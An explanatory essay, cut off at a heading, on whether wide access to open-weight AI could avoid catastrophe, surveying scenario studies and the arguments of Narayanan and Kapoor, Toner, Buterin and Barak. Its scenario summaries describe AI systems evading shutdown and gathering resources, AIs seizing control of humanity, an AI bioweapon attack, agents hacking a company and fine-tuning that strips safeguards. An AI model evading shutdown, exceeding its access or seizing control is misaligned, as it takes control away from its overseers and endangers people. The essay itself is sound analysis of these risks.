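# Could advanced AI be widely accessible without catastrophe, and what would that world look like?

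## What the question asks

Wide access to advanced AI means nearly anyone can use a highly capable AI system, through downloaded weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a cheap service or a leaked copy. Some researchers think societies could live with this indefinitely. Others expect it to end in a disaster that nobody recovers from, or doubt that access would stay wide for long.

The hopeful claim is easiest to judge through a concrete scenario. Someone rents a few hours of computing from a company she has never dealt with and runs a model about as good as the previous year's best. Nobody asks what she wants it for. A fraud ring in another country does the same, and so does the intelligence service of a small state. Fraud and computer break-ins have become cheap to carry out, most companies have suffered one or the other, and people no longer trust a familiar voice on the phone.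 Yet civilisation continues, with hospitals open, wages paid and governments still changing at elections.

Much of this already exists. On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared its score on a combined index of tests with the scores of closed models, and found that Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached the same level 64 days earlier. Renting machines to run open models is also routine. Fireworks, which runs these models for paying customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. The delay is longer on home computers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimated that it takes up to a year before consumer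 hardware can match a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models at a given date.

### Degrees of access

The most controlled form of wide access is a monitored service. The developer keeps the model on its own computers and customers send requests over the internet, so the developer can refuse requests, close accounts, or fix a flaw for every customer at once. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released all their flagships of November 2026 this way. The most expensive cost $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, a price that excludes almost nobody. Vetting can exclude some buyers. Anthropic also sells Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as its public flagship but with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and buyers generally have to pass a verification programme to use it.

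In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted at least 700 million weekly users of the leading AI systems. If wide access meant only access to a monitored service, the world would already have achieved it without a catastrophe.

Open weights go further, because the developer publishes the model's trained parameters and others can run and alter it without the developer's control. The term does not imply that the training data or training code is public, as *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) makes explicit. The developer's loss of control is what matters for safety. Bengio and colleagues point out that users can train such a model further on their own examples until it stops refusing requests, that the developer cannot make anyone install a fix, and that a release is irreversible because anyone who saved the file still has it, even if a hosting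 site takes down its copy. Thieves who stole a closed model would gain the same freedom, though as of December 2025 Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case.

The furthest degree of access is the ability to train a frontier model oneself. Very few organisations have it, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Downloading a model's weights lets someone retune it but not build its successor. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reserves the label "fully open source" for releases that include the training data, code and documentation along with the weights, which is everything someone would need to reproduce the model except the computers. Such releases are rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the information about data that the Open Source Initiative,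 which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for.

The dispute is mainly about open weights, because people are still debating whether to allow their release, and a release can't be undone. A company or government can withdraw access to a monitored service, and almost nobody can train a frontier model. Mozilla reports that in the summer of 2026 Washington "debated a ban and declined it", and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes release by tiers, with more openness for models shown to be safe. A cheap service that runs open weights raises the same problem, because a customer turned away by one host can go to another or buy the hardware.

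What counts as "advanced" AI changes as models improve. The diffusion lag is the time between a capability first appearing in a frontier model and appearing in a model that anyone can run. On 3 December 2026, Raschka put it at 93 days for the best open-weight model. If the lag stayed near three months, nearly anyone could use each new frontier capability soon after it appeared, including capabilities that no model has yet. So a person may be comfortable with strangers running the models of 2026 and still have no view about strangers running those of 2032.

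### How bad a catastrophe has to be

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same measure, "the extinction of humanity or its permanent disempowerment". People could live in comfort and still have suffered the second kind of catastrophe if machines or a dynasty of rulers decided everything for them and nobody could ever change that.

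This is a very high bar, and events that cause enormous suffering can fall short of it. With a little over eight billion people alive, an engineered disease that killed one person in a hundred would cause about eighty million deaths, on the scale of the Second World War. It would not be an existential catastrophe, provided that the survivors could rebuild, as they did after 1945. Showing that humanity would survive wide access is therefore not enough to show that wide access is desirable.

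The everyday harms are far smaller, but they never stop. For 2025, the FBI's annual report on online crime counted AI-assisted crime separately for the first time. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, losses linked to AI were $893 million out of more than $20 billion in all, and the FBI warned that the AI figure may be too low. Official tallies miss a great deal. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) gives a record $15.9 billion in reported losses from scams of every kind, compared with estimates of more than $500 billion a year.

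If the AI-linked losses recorded by the FBI grew a hundredfold, to about $90 billion a year, they would ruin a great many households but equal roughly 0.3% of the American economy of some $30 trillion. That percentage is only a guide to scale, because fraud transfers more money than it destroys and some victims lose things that matter more than money. Harm of this kind could go on for decades without coming near the threshold.

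Rogue actors are people, groups or states that use AI to cause serious harm outside the law. The imagined society relies mostly on reactive defence against them, which means protection that defenders build or deploy only after an attack method is in use. For example, a bank adds a check on large transfers after criminals have used enough cloned voices to commit fraud. Bengio and colleagues sort protective measures by whether they help a society resist a shock beforehand, absorb it, recover from it or adapt for the next one. Reactive defence gives up much of the resistance and relies on the other three. That may be good enough for card fraud, but it is useless against a harm that leaves nobody to adapt.

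The cost of reactive defence depends on the offence-defence balance, which is the cost of a successful attack compared with the cost of preventing or absorbing it. If a gang can break into a small firm for $500, and the firm would have to spend $50,000 a year to stop it (both figures are invented), the balance favours the gang. AI could lower either sum. Which one falls faster is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between software and disease.

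### Four kinds of future

Two questions, whether access is wide or narrow and whether an existential catastrophe occurs, divide the possible futures into four.

| | No existential catastrophe | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Wide access | Harm is chronic, defence is mostly reactive, and civilisation continues. In a happier version defenders get ahead and the harm shrinks. | A rogue actor causes something unrecoverable, or AI agents that nobody controls displace the people who started them. |
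| Narrow access | A few firms or states hold the best AI and stay answerable to everyone else, or rule in a way that people can later undo. | The few lose control of their own system, or make their rule permanent and squander humanity's prospects. |

*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), uses similar axes. It sorts its scenarios by whether AI development is centralised or decentralised and whether progress is fast or gradual, and treats catastrophe as a possible ending rather than an axis.

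The claim under test belongs in the upper left, where access is wide and there is no catastrophe. Catastrophe can also happen when access is narrow, as in the lower right. A single developer with excellent security could still lose control of the AI it built. Narrowing access closes off some routes to catastrophe but not this one, though people who worry about open weights sometimes write as if narrow access were the safe choice.

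The boundary between the columns is also unclear in the narrow row. A concentrated outcome is a future in which one or a few firms, states or people control the AI on which everyone else depends. One version is technofeudalism, in which the owners of digital infrastructure charge rent to the people who depend on it and set the rules they live by. Whether a concentrated outcome counts as an existential catastrophe depends on whether it ever ends and on what its rulers do with the future. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", the view that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI could overpower all others and then keep anyone from displacing it. If that actor governed badly and permanently, the outcome would belong in the right-hand column even if nobody had released a virus or lost control of an AI.

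### What "plausible" requires

An outcome can be plausible without being probable. Bengio and colleagues call it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow, plausible that it will continue at its current rate, and plausible that it will accelerate dramatically, though these cannot all come true. In this sense, a world with wide access to advanced AI is plausible if three conditions could hold together for decades, and a few calm years would be little evidence that they could.

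The first is that access stays wide. Developers have to keep publishing weights, governments have to let them, and ordinary people have to be able to afford to run the models. Supply does not currently depend on one company or country. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that Mistral, in France, published the weights of its Large 4 in the same week as Moonshot's release. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model on Raschka's index. Cost looks like the smallest worry, since Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. But each release depends on a developer being willing to give away something very expensive, and a government that has declined a ban once can reconsider it. The lag between the leading models and those available to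 the public could also widen. According to the dominance doctrine, once AI systems do most AI research, the leader's advantage compounds and the public's models fall further behind every month.

Avoiding catastrophe also requires that no single misuse or accident be unrecoverable. A low average risk per person can still add up to a high total risk. Suppose that a million people each had the means to cause such an event, and that each had a one in a billion chance of doing so in any given year. The total risk would be about one in a thousand per year. Over a century, if the years are independent, it would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or nearly 10%. With ten million such people, the risk over a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. These inputs are made up, but the calculation shows why opponents of wide access care so much about how many people have it. The argument assumes that a model can give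 private individuals the means to cause such an event. If no model can, the number of people running one does not affect this risk.

The final condition is that the arrangement lasts. It can fail even if everyone keeps their copy of the model. If crime rises, people may give police and platforms powers they would once have refused, and those powers may remain after crime falls. Or the owners of chips and data centres may end up dictating terms to people who own only software.

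Meeting one of these conditions can make another harder to meet. Close surveillance of laboratories and computers might make an unrecoverable attack much less likely, but it might also narrow access or give the people who run it the kind of power that the last condition rules out. An answer therefore has to satisfy all the conditions at once.

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion mainly by how powerful experts expect AI to become. Opinion divides differently over what will become of wide access. One view is that societies can adapt to widely available AI. Its supporters focus on resilience, a society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm without controlling who has the technology.

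A more pessimistic view is that wide access to advanced AI leads to catastrophe unless someone restricts it. People who hold this view favour nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain a dangerous capability, as states have tried to do with nuclear weapons.

Others think wide access will not last, because power concentrates in a few hands regardless of the law on open weights. They think a free copy of a model matters little compared with owning the infrastructure that AI runs on.

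## What scenario writers say such a world would look like

Government planners and think tanks have written stories about this future, with dates and invented companies, so that officials can test policies against them. The writers have to decide who gets attacked and who pays for the repairs, details that people can leave out when they argue about open weights in general terms.

### An open frontier in 2030

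The closest official version of such a world is Open Frontier, one of five futures in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The office scored each future from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties. Open Frontier gets a 5 for distribution, with many companies and countries competing to build the best models and open-weight models performing about as well as closed ones. It gets only 2 for security and 1 for capability, though a capability score of 1 still means AI substantially better than that of 2026.

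In this scenario, conflict disrupts the supply of chips and progress slows after 2028. By then, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity, but skilled people are still better at open-ended work such as strategy and negotiation. Most businesses find they don't need the leading closed models and switch to cheaper open ones. The frontier companies lose value, which sets off a wider market correction. By 2030, prices are low, and Chinese systems are the default outside the United States and Europe.

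Hackers also benefit from AI. Criminal groups and states launch frequent attacks, AI can run campaigns that last weeks, and attackers generally stay ahead of defenders. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, and some of these systems have gathered resources, evaded shutdown and caused outages. The economy still grows. The office's only comment on the misuse of science is a warning that malicious actors could use open models to cause serious harm. No such attack happens in its scenario, so readers can't tell whether this society would survive one.

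Open Frontier replaces AI Wild West, a scenario that the office drew up in 2023 and published in 2025. The office gave more space to the benefits of open models and cut the capability score from 3 to 1. AI progress now slows down instead of continuing at its existing pace. None of the faster scenarios in the 2026 set has access this wide. Augmented Growth comes closest, scoring 3 for both capability and distribution. In that scenario, dangerous incidents frighten allied countries into adopting shared safety standards that work fairly well. In Take-Off, the fastest scenario, notable developers have stopped publishing model weights.

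The office reasons that fast progress takes vast amounts of data and computing, which gives large companies control over access, while a slowdown lets others catch up. It concedes that events have not followed this pattern so far. The gap between open and closed models shrank during a period of rapid progress. The link between wide access and slow AI progress is therefore a shaky assumption.

Another of the office's scenarios, Slow Burn, has equally capable AI but a security score of 4. Attacks are still common, but defenders find and fix flaws more effectively, and new software has far fewer of them. The office chose both outcomes in advance, so comparing them can't show whether open models cause the worse outcome. The office also left out any response by the British government, because the scenarios are for testing policies. A country under attack on this scale would surely respond, so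 Open Frontier probably overstates the harm to Britain.

### The decentralised branches

CFG's two Plateau scenarios describe slow AI progress and diverge in mid-2027. In both, developers run short of good training data, investors lose confidence, and engineers shrink capable models enough to run offline on phones and laptops.

In the gentler ending, "A bright winter", a last enormous training run disappoints and AI shares crash. People keep using the models they already have. Cybercrime has risen, but large companies and essential services defend themselves with AI, and most people have time to adapt. Nobody makes a new bioweapon, partly because international rules have made biological supplies more secure and partly because AI models still cannot simulate particular viral mutations accurately. Much of this safety depends on the technology's limits and would be lost if the models improved.

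The other ending is Decentralised mayhem. The enormous training run succeeds, rival firms hire away the researchers who know how it worked, and four months later an American company publishes the weights of a comparable model. The company has built in protections meant to survive retraining, but a research collective defeats them in December 2027 and uncensored versions spread. Gangs and lone hackers then attack in such numbers that shops, delivery networks and town governments buckle. The United States, the EU and China ban publishing models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps, a measure of the computing used in training). By mid-2029 a new equilibrium is forming, "defined less by trust and more by constant vigilance".

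This is the closest CFG comes to chronic harm without catastrophe, and even here access has narrowed. The newest and strongest models are closed, and the public still has the open models released before the ban.

The assumption of slow progress also looks dated. The Centre for Future Generations' text covers developments only up to April 2025, and in Plateau, AI agents still lose track during long tasks. By February 2026, according to the Government Office for Science, frontier models could complete software tasks of about 12 hours roughly half the time. That measure covers only software, and progress could still stall later. But the early chapters of A bright winter already look too slow, which makes it less reassuring.

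CFG's Take-off scenario also includes open weights, in a world of very fast AI progress. A Chinese company publishes two of its three superintelligent models, mainly because it fears American dominance. Cyberattacks cause frequent outages in sectors without technical infrastructure. Terrorists then use one of the open models, with its safeguards removed, to make a virus, which they release at an airport. Intelligence agencies raise the alarm just in time to cancel flights, a strict lockdown contains the outbreak, and a few people die. Containing the virus depends on that timely warning and on the agencies having their own superintelligent AI.

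Society has muddled through up to this point, but in both endings of Take-off, AI systems come to run the world in practice. In one, people grow rich and partly withdraw from politics. In the other, the AI systems seize control and leave a dwindling human population in comfortable reserves, which is an existential catastrophe. In this story, wide access is survivable for only a short time, and terrorism does not end that period.

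### Deliberate defence and private gates

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, offers a more optimistic version in *AI Pathways*. Its scenario for 2035 follows d/acc, or defensive acceleration, an idea from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. Buterin wants people to prioritize speeding up technologies that protect over those that attack. People in "A bright winter" are safe partly because AI fell short of expectations. A d/acc society can't count on that, so its safety has to come from protective tools that are built early enough and widely held. These tools are hard to fund because people benefit from cleaner air in public buildings or safer shared software even if they contributed nothing, and because the need is least obvious before the first disaster.

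Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects people to protect themselves in a less public-spirited way. In his essay series *AI and Leviathan* (2023), he asks readers to imagine that everyone suddenly owns glasses that see through walls and clothes. People could get used to being seen, they could shield their homes and clothing, or the state could ban the glasses and enforce the ban. With cheap AI, society faces the same choice for many kinds of harm at once, and Hammond doubts that public institutions can adapt as quickly as the technology spreads.

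Private organisations can act faster than governments because they don't have to pass laws. The owner of a housing estate or an online platform can check identities, watch everyone inside and expel anyone who breaks the rules. As harmful capabilities become easier to obtain, open streets and websites become worse places to do business. People who can afford to leave them move more of their lives into private estates and platforms, each with its own rules.

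Ride-hailing apps show the mechanism on a small scale. Passengers get into a stranger's car because the company tracks the trip and drops badly rated drivers, so the city's taxi licence matters less than it did. The argument is strongest for threats that exclusion can stop, such as a fraudster with an anonymous account. It is much weaker for power cuts and for viruses, which cleaners and delivery drivers can carry into any estate.

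### Stories without odds

These scenarios don't show how likely such a world is. The Government Office for Science treated likelihoods as outside the scope of its work, and the Centre for Future Generations considered assigning them but chose not to. Each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less probable. Six of the steps in Decentralised mayhem are a breakthrough, the spread of its methods, an open release, the defeat of its protections, a period of ignored warnings, and a new equilibrium. If each had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, which is an invented and rather generous figure, the probability of all six would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

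The choice of which scenarios to write also distorts the picture. The Centre for Future Generations started with nine yes-or-no conditions, which make 512 combinations, and used judgement to narrow them down. It dropped the combination of powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely", but because it considered stories of misuse more relevant to policy. It counted misuse as large-scale if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in economic damage or a change of more than 3% in an election outcome.

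The set deliberately leaves out a world where powerful open models exist and the harm stays below those levels, which is close to what the optimists claim is possible. A bright winter only partly fills the gap, because companies there publish older or smaller models. The gloom of CFG's open-weight stories is therefore not evidence that such a world can't happen.

### Five places in the same world

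The Centre for Future Generations also left out most day-to-day disruption and effects on particular sectors. The British scenarios give few details of daily life too, so describing it means combining details from both sets and inferring a fair amount.

A hospital would benefit considerably from AI. In A bright winter, doctors use AI for diagnosis and learn to check its recommendations, and in Decentralised mayhem, public services value open-weight models because they can use them while safeguarding sensitive data. CFG describes no attack on a hospital, but its ransomware gangs, criminals who lock a victim's files and demand payment, cripple town governments, and in Open Frontier hostile actors disrupt critical infrastructure. We can infer that a similar attack on a hospital would lock its records, force staff to work on paper and send ambulances elsewhere. The hospital would probably be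 better protected than most organisations, since essential services in A bright winter have strong AI-assisted defences. We can also infer that taxpayers or insured patients would fund those defences, and that patients would have operations postponed.

A small firm does worse. It can adapt an open model to its trade at minimal cost, as the Government Office for Science notes, and a nimble start-up may overtake a slower rival this way. But in the Decentralised mayhem scenario, small firms are the typical victims, because the attacks, though often shallow, are so numerous that unprotected systems fail. The firm ends up buying protection from companies that sell closed models, and resents having to, since the AI industry created the demand by publishing unsafe systems. Presumably it passes some of the cost on to customers. Its own defences would not be enough either, because even a bakery with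 excellent security runs out of flour if its supplier's delivery system is down.

Households get a cheap, capable assistant on their phones that works without a connection, but they also face scams and false news. In CFG's story, older people feel increasingly shut out. Governments run campaigns to teach people how to recognise AI-made scams, but these offer little protection because they can't stop a payment. Banks can, so they would probably become households' main protection, by delaying large transfers and repeating identity checks. Victims would bear their own losses unless the law made banks refund them, in which case all customers would share the cost. In Open Frontier, households may also lose income, because many office workers who lose their jobs to AI find new ones only at significantly lower pay.

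The scenarios contain almost nothing about local police, which may be realistic. In Decentralised mayhem, the EU turns its cybersecurity agency into a cross-border police force, NATO runs a round-the-clock centre, and the leading powers often ignore attacks on their rivals. The rest of this paragraph is inference. AI would help a town's officers sort through phone records and camera footage, but they would also face forged evidence and fake emergency calls, and many thefts would lead to someone abroad whose police never reply. Police computers may share a network with the town governments that the gangs cripple, so local forces would rely on national agencies or hired firms for protection. Taxpayers would fund this, and everyone would lose some privacy if the police responded with more surveillance.

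A weak state may gain the most from widely accessible AI but have the least power to keep those gains. The Government Office for Science expects middle powers in Open Frontier to depend less on the United States. By inference, a poorer government would also get software and expert advice it could never have afforded, and its intelligence service would get a cheap way to hack its neighbours. But countries in Open Frontier come to depend on China, which uses its hold on their infrastructure to gain influence. In Take-off, AI-assisted defence remains too expensive for many regions. Such a state would probably accept protection from whichever power supplies its AI, and give contracts, data or diplomatic support in return. Its citizens would suffer outages. The richer ones would hire their own guards, and Hammond's gates would probably go up first in such states.

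### Three worlds under one description

These stories tend not to distinguish between three conditions that would feel very different to live in. The mildest, found in a bright winter, is steady nuisance. Losses are frequent but small relative to the economy, and predictable enough for companies to insure against and banks to budget for.

Repeated large disasters that a society recovers from differ from steady losses, even if the average loss is the same. One society might lose $100 billion every year, and another might lose nothing for nine years and $1 trillion in the tenth. Insurers would find the steady loss far easier to handle. For the society with rare disasters, the time it takes to rebuild matters a great deal. Suppose disasters arrive at random, once in ten years on average, and each takes four years to repair. The chance that another arrives before the repairs end is 1 − e^(−4/10),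 or about 33%. If disasters come every five years on average, the chance is 1 − e^(−4/5), or about 55%, and the society spends more than half its time rebuilding.

CFG's airport attack is a near miss of this kind, but the story doesn't show whether the authorities would stop a second one. Open Frontier combines the two conditions by counting routine cybercrime and the disruption of critical infrastructure towards one security score, so a reader can't tell whether the damage is constant or concentrated in a few terrible months.

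Retreating into protected enclaves can look like success because the people inside suffer fewer losses, and companies and insurers count those losses most carefully. Attackers turn to the people left outside. In Decentralised mayhem, the small firms that have to buy protection from a few vendors are already partway to this arrangement, though CFG describes the result as a new equilibrium for everyone. Models are still free to download, but people have to pay for safety. A family outside an enclave can run the same AI as a family inside but gets far less from it, because the banks, schools and employers inside won't deal with people they can't verify.

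## The view that societies can adapt to widely available AI

People who think wide access to advanced AI is survivable rely more on protections shared by the whole society than on private barriers. These protections include email filters, bank rules, cleaner indoor air and software that updates itself. Nobody has to buy access to them, and most of them work whichever model an attacker uses.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, gave this view its best-known form in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, even though both transformed society. They expect people to stay in control of AI and its largest effects to take decades. They think the usual conception of superintelligence is incoherent.

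### Slow institutions and fast criminals

A better AI method changes little until someone builds a product with it and organisations rearrange their work around the product, which can take decades. Electricity barely showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their factories around production lines. Generative AI looked similar in August 2024, when 40% of American adults used it, but so rarely that it took up 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

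Caution slows adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to be cautious, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same caution wherever AI could do serious damage by accident.

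Criminals have no such reason to adopt AI slowly. A fraud ring needs no regulator's approval and loses little if an attempt fails. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) explains that its authors' forecast about jobs rests on slow adoption, but their case about misuse rests on the offence-defence balance and on how well societies build resilience.

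Attackers who use AI still have to do the rest of the job themselves, which slows them down. Someone who wants to start an epidemic must obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and acquire practical skills that are hard to learn from written advice. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026) that most cybercriminals use fairly simple technology and that their main difficulty is turning a break-in into money. Defenders can act at any of these steps without changing or restricting the model.

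### Protection beyond the model

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but whether a request is harmful often depends on facts it doesn't contain. A salesman and a fraudster may ask for the same persuasive email in identical words. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think refusals will always be too strict for honest users or too weak against determined attackers. They would put the main defences where an attack meets its target. For phishing, these include email filters, browser warnings, operating systems that block unauthorised access, and staff training. Engineers developed such defences against human fraudsters and can strengthen them against fraudsters who use AI.

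The two authors oppose nonproliferation partly because they think it can't last. Many organisations already know how to train capable models, and the cost keeps falling. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020, by one estimate. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If the cost kept falling tenfold every two years, which is a lot to infer from one company's claim, it would be $460 by 2028. A rule covering everyone able to train such a model would then have to cover private individuals.

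States could enforce nuclear nonproliferation, at enormous expense, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent bottleneck for AI. Export controls can limit access to advanced chips, but they don't stop anyone from downloading a finished model. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that nonproliferation can delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most, unless governments also restrict open weights and even paid access to closed models. They fear that governments would then want the same powers over the next technology.

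Successfully restricting AI would create its own danger. If a few permitted models served everyone, one flaw would expose every business built on them, much as worms in the 2000s exploited the world's dependence on Microsoft Windows. A government that counted on scarcity might also neglect its other defences, leaving it unprepared if somebody leaked the weights or found a much cheaper way to train a model. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a single point of failure. Their argument is strong against relying on restriction alone, but weaker against combining a short delay with resilience. They also think that testing models before release could help if it gives defenders more time.

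### A revised forecast

Kapoor and Narayanan's main historical evidence comes from software security. Fuzzers, which automatically feed a program vast numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, have for years found flaws at a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, but defenders benefited because they had deeper access to their own systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan also recall that 15-year-olds could for a while bring down leading shopping sites and search engines on the early internet, and they expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

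The comparison with fuzzers is weakened by the fact that a person has to turn the flaw a fuzzer finds into an attack, while AI agents can increasingly do both. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. By September, Narayanan and Kapoor were calling cyberattacks an urgent risk because agents can carry them out on their own. They thought it plausible that AI would upset the offence-defence balance, and they compared what may be coming to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that disabled thousands of computers in 1988. They also admitted that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

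Their main recommendation is still to build downstream defences and resilience, because neither better-behaved models nor closer supervision by the developer restrains a malicious user. They now think there is less time to do this than they had expected.

### Using the head start

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, also rejects nonproliferation. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she starts from a fear common in AI safety circles, that advanced AI will make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release novel bioweapons. She wants people to prepare defences during the adaptation buffer, the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread. She considers this more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to keep the capability scarce.

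Developers and governments can use the buffer to give defenders a head start. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that frontier systems could find and fix software flaws before attackers with weaker, widely available systems can exploit them. For example, a developer can give its most dangerous capabilities only to vetted users, through a trusted access programme.

Whether the buffer is long enough depends on how long the defence takes. With a lag of about three months, as Raschka measured for the best open-weight model, a software company might finish an urgent round of fixes. A hypothetical city that needed 18 months to replace the controls of its water system would have to start 15 months before the capability first appeared, based on a forecast. Governments do sometimes act that early. Bernardi and colleagues cite two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, that invested in hardening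 infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding flaws.

### A cloned voice, stage by stage

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the attempt succeeds, and the success has wider effects. Restrictions limit development and spread. Adaptation means accepting that both will happen and aiming to avoid the dangerous use, defend against it or remedy its effects. Their running example is a targeted phishing email, but the same stages fit a fraud in which a criminal phones a retired man using a copy of his daughter's voice and asks for money.

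Avoidance means making the call harder to attempt or less attractive. Phone companies can block calls from faked numbers, and banks can check who opens the accounts that gangs use to collect money. Prosecution also counts as avoidance, though it comes after the call, because the prospect of punishment can deter people from making it.

Once the scam call has begun, defence means stopping the money from leaving the man's account. He can hang up and dial his daughter's usual number. If he is too frightened to think of that, his bank can still hold the payment. *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2025) recommends AI that learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. Such a system would flag a first transfer of $5,000 to a stranger however convincing the voice was, so the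 bank wouldn't need to know that the caller had used AI.

Remedy begins after the money has left the man's account. His bank can ask the receiving bank to freeze it, and the police can warn other banks about the receiving account. The law may also require the bank to refund him. Freezing the money takes it away from the gang, while a refund lets the gang keep its profit and shifts the loss to the bank. That loss does give the bank a reason to improve its checks.

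The effects of measures at different stages multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that a gang makes 100,000 scam calls a year, 2% succeed and each success brings in $5,000. Victims lose 100,000 × 0.02 × $5,000, or $10 million. If avoidance halves the number of calls, defence halves the success rate and freezing funds recovers half of what the gang takes, the loss falls to an eighth, or $1.25 million. The gang's takings per call also drop from $100 to $25, so a call that costs $30 to make would lose money.

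Cheap AI can reverse this. If a call costs $1, the gang profits again. If it makes ten times as many calls, the loss rises to $12.5 million, more than before anyone adapted. Defenders would have to keep improving as calls got cheaper.

### When both sides have the AI

Vitalik Buterin also wants to build up defences, but he takes seriously the possibility of much more powerful AI. His *d/acc* (2025) explains the idea behind the Foresight Institute's optimistic scenario, "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". If people speed up technology without favouring defence, he expects a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a protector who takes charge and never gives up power. If they favour defence but put a central authority in control of it, that authority may be the danger. He also argues that trying to slow all technology down rewards whoever cheats.

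In July 2025, Buterin applied this reasoning to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had published that April. In its darker ending, the leading American and Chinese AIs combine in a system called Consensus-1, which kills nearly everyone in mid-2030 with quietly spreading bioweapons. *My response to AI 2027* accepts the scenario's pace of AI progress for the sake of argument, but objects that only the attacker benefits from it. In the story, medicine can cure cancer and ageing by 2029, yet people face the attack with roughly the defences of 2025.

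Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters. He supposes that better air could cut the transmission of disease fourfold, quick warnings to infected people threefold and stronger immune defences 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these would cut transmission 18-fold, and he thinks a cut of about this size would stop even measles from spreading. Developers would use AI to find the bugs in their software before releasing it. To resist manipulation, each person would have a loyal AI on their own device. It could be slightly weaker than the manipulator's AI because the person would also be using their own judgment.

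Buterin says this depends on three conditions. Local authorities must run physical security without being controlled by the leading AI, that AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody prepares. Consensus-1 puts the first condition in doubt, since people might have to get their defensive tools from the systems that were planning to kill them.

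He would spread AI more widely to help prevent that situation. He argues that defence is unrealistic in exactly those worlds where one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. He does not say that people should speed up frontier AI as long as they publish it, and he still wants superintelligence to arrive later rather than sooner.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues that societies can adapt in the case of software, and his argument does not assume superintelligence. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Windows on Theory, he blames insecure software largely on financial incentives. New features attract customers, while a security flaw costs the developer nothing until someone exploits it, and even then other people often bear the harm. The typesetting program TeX is nearly free of bugs because its author, Donald Knuth,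 stopped adding features in 1990 and has only fixed bugs since.

If AI makes programming almost free, companies no longer have to choose between adding features and fixing bugs. AI may eventually help them prove mathematically that complex programs behave as intended. It could also install updates and watch for intruders around the clock at hospitals and city halls that can't afford the security staff to do so now. Barak concludes that AI will eventually help cyber defenders more than attackers, although attackers may adopt it earlier.

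He also argues that if more computing power makes an AI more capable, and law-abiding people have far more computing power than criminals, they can outthink criminals in many kinds of contest. Defenders could therefore have the advantage even if everyone had the same model, because a gang that downloads it can't run as many copies as a large company can. But this helps a town hall only if someone uses that computing power on its behalf.

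Barak also suggests that protecting many different systems could partly mean updating one AI layer they share. That would be very convenient for small organisations. But it would also recreate the dependence on a single product that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about, so the shared layer would need several competing suppliers.

### Who deploys first

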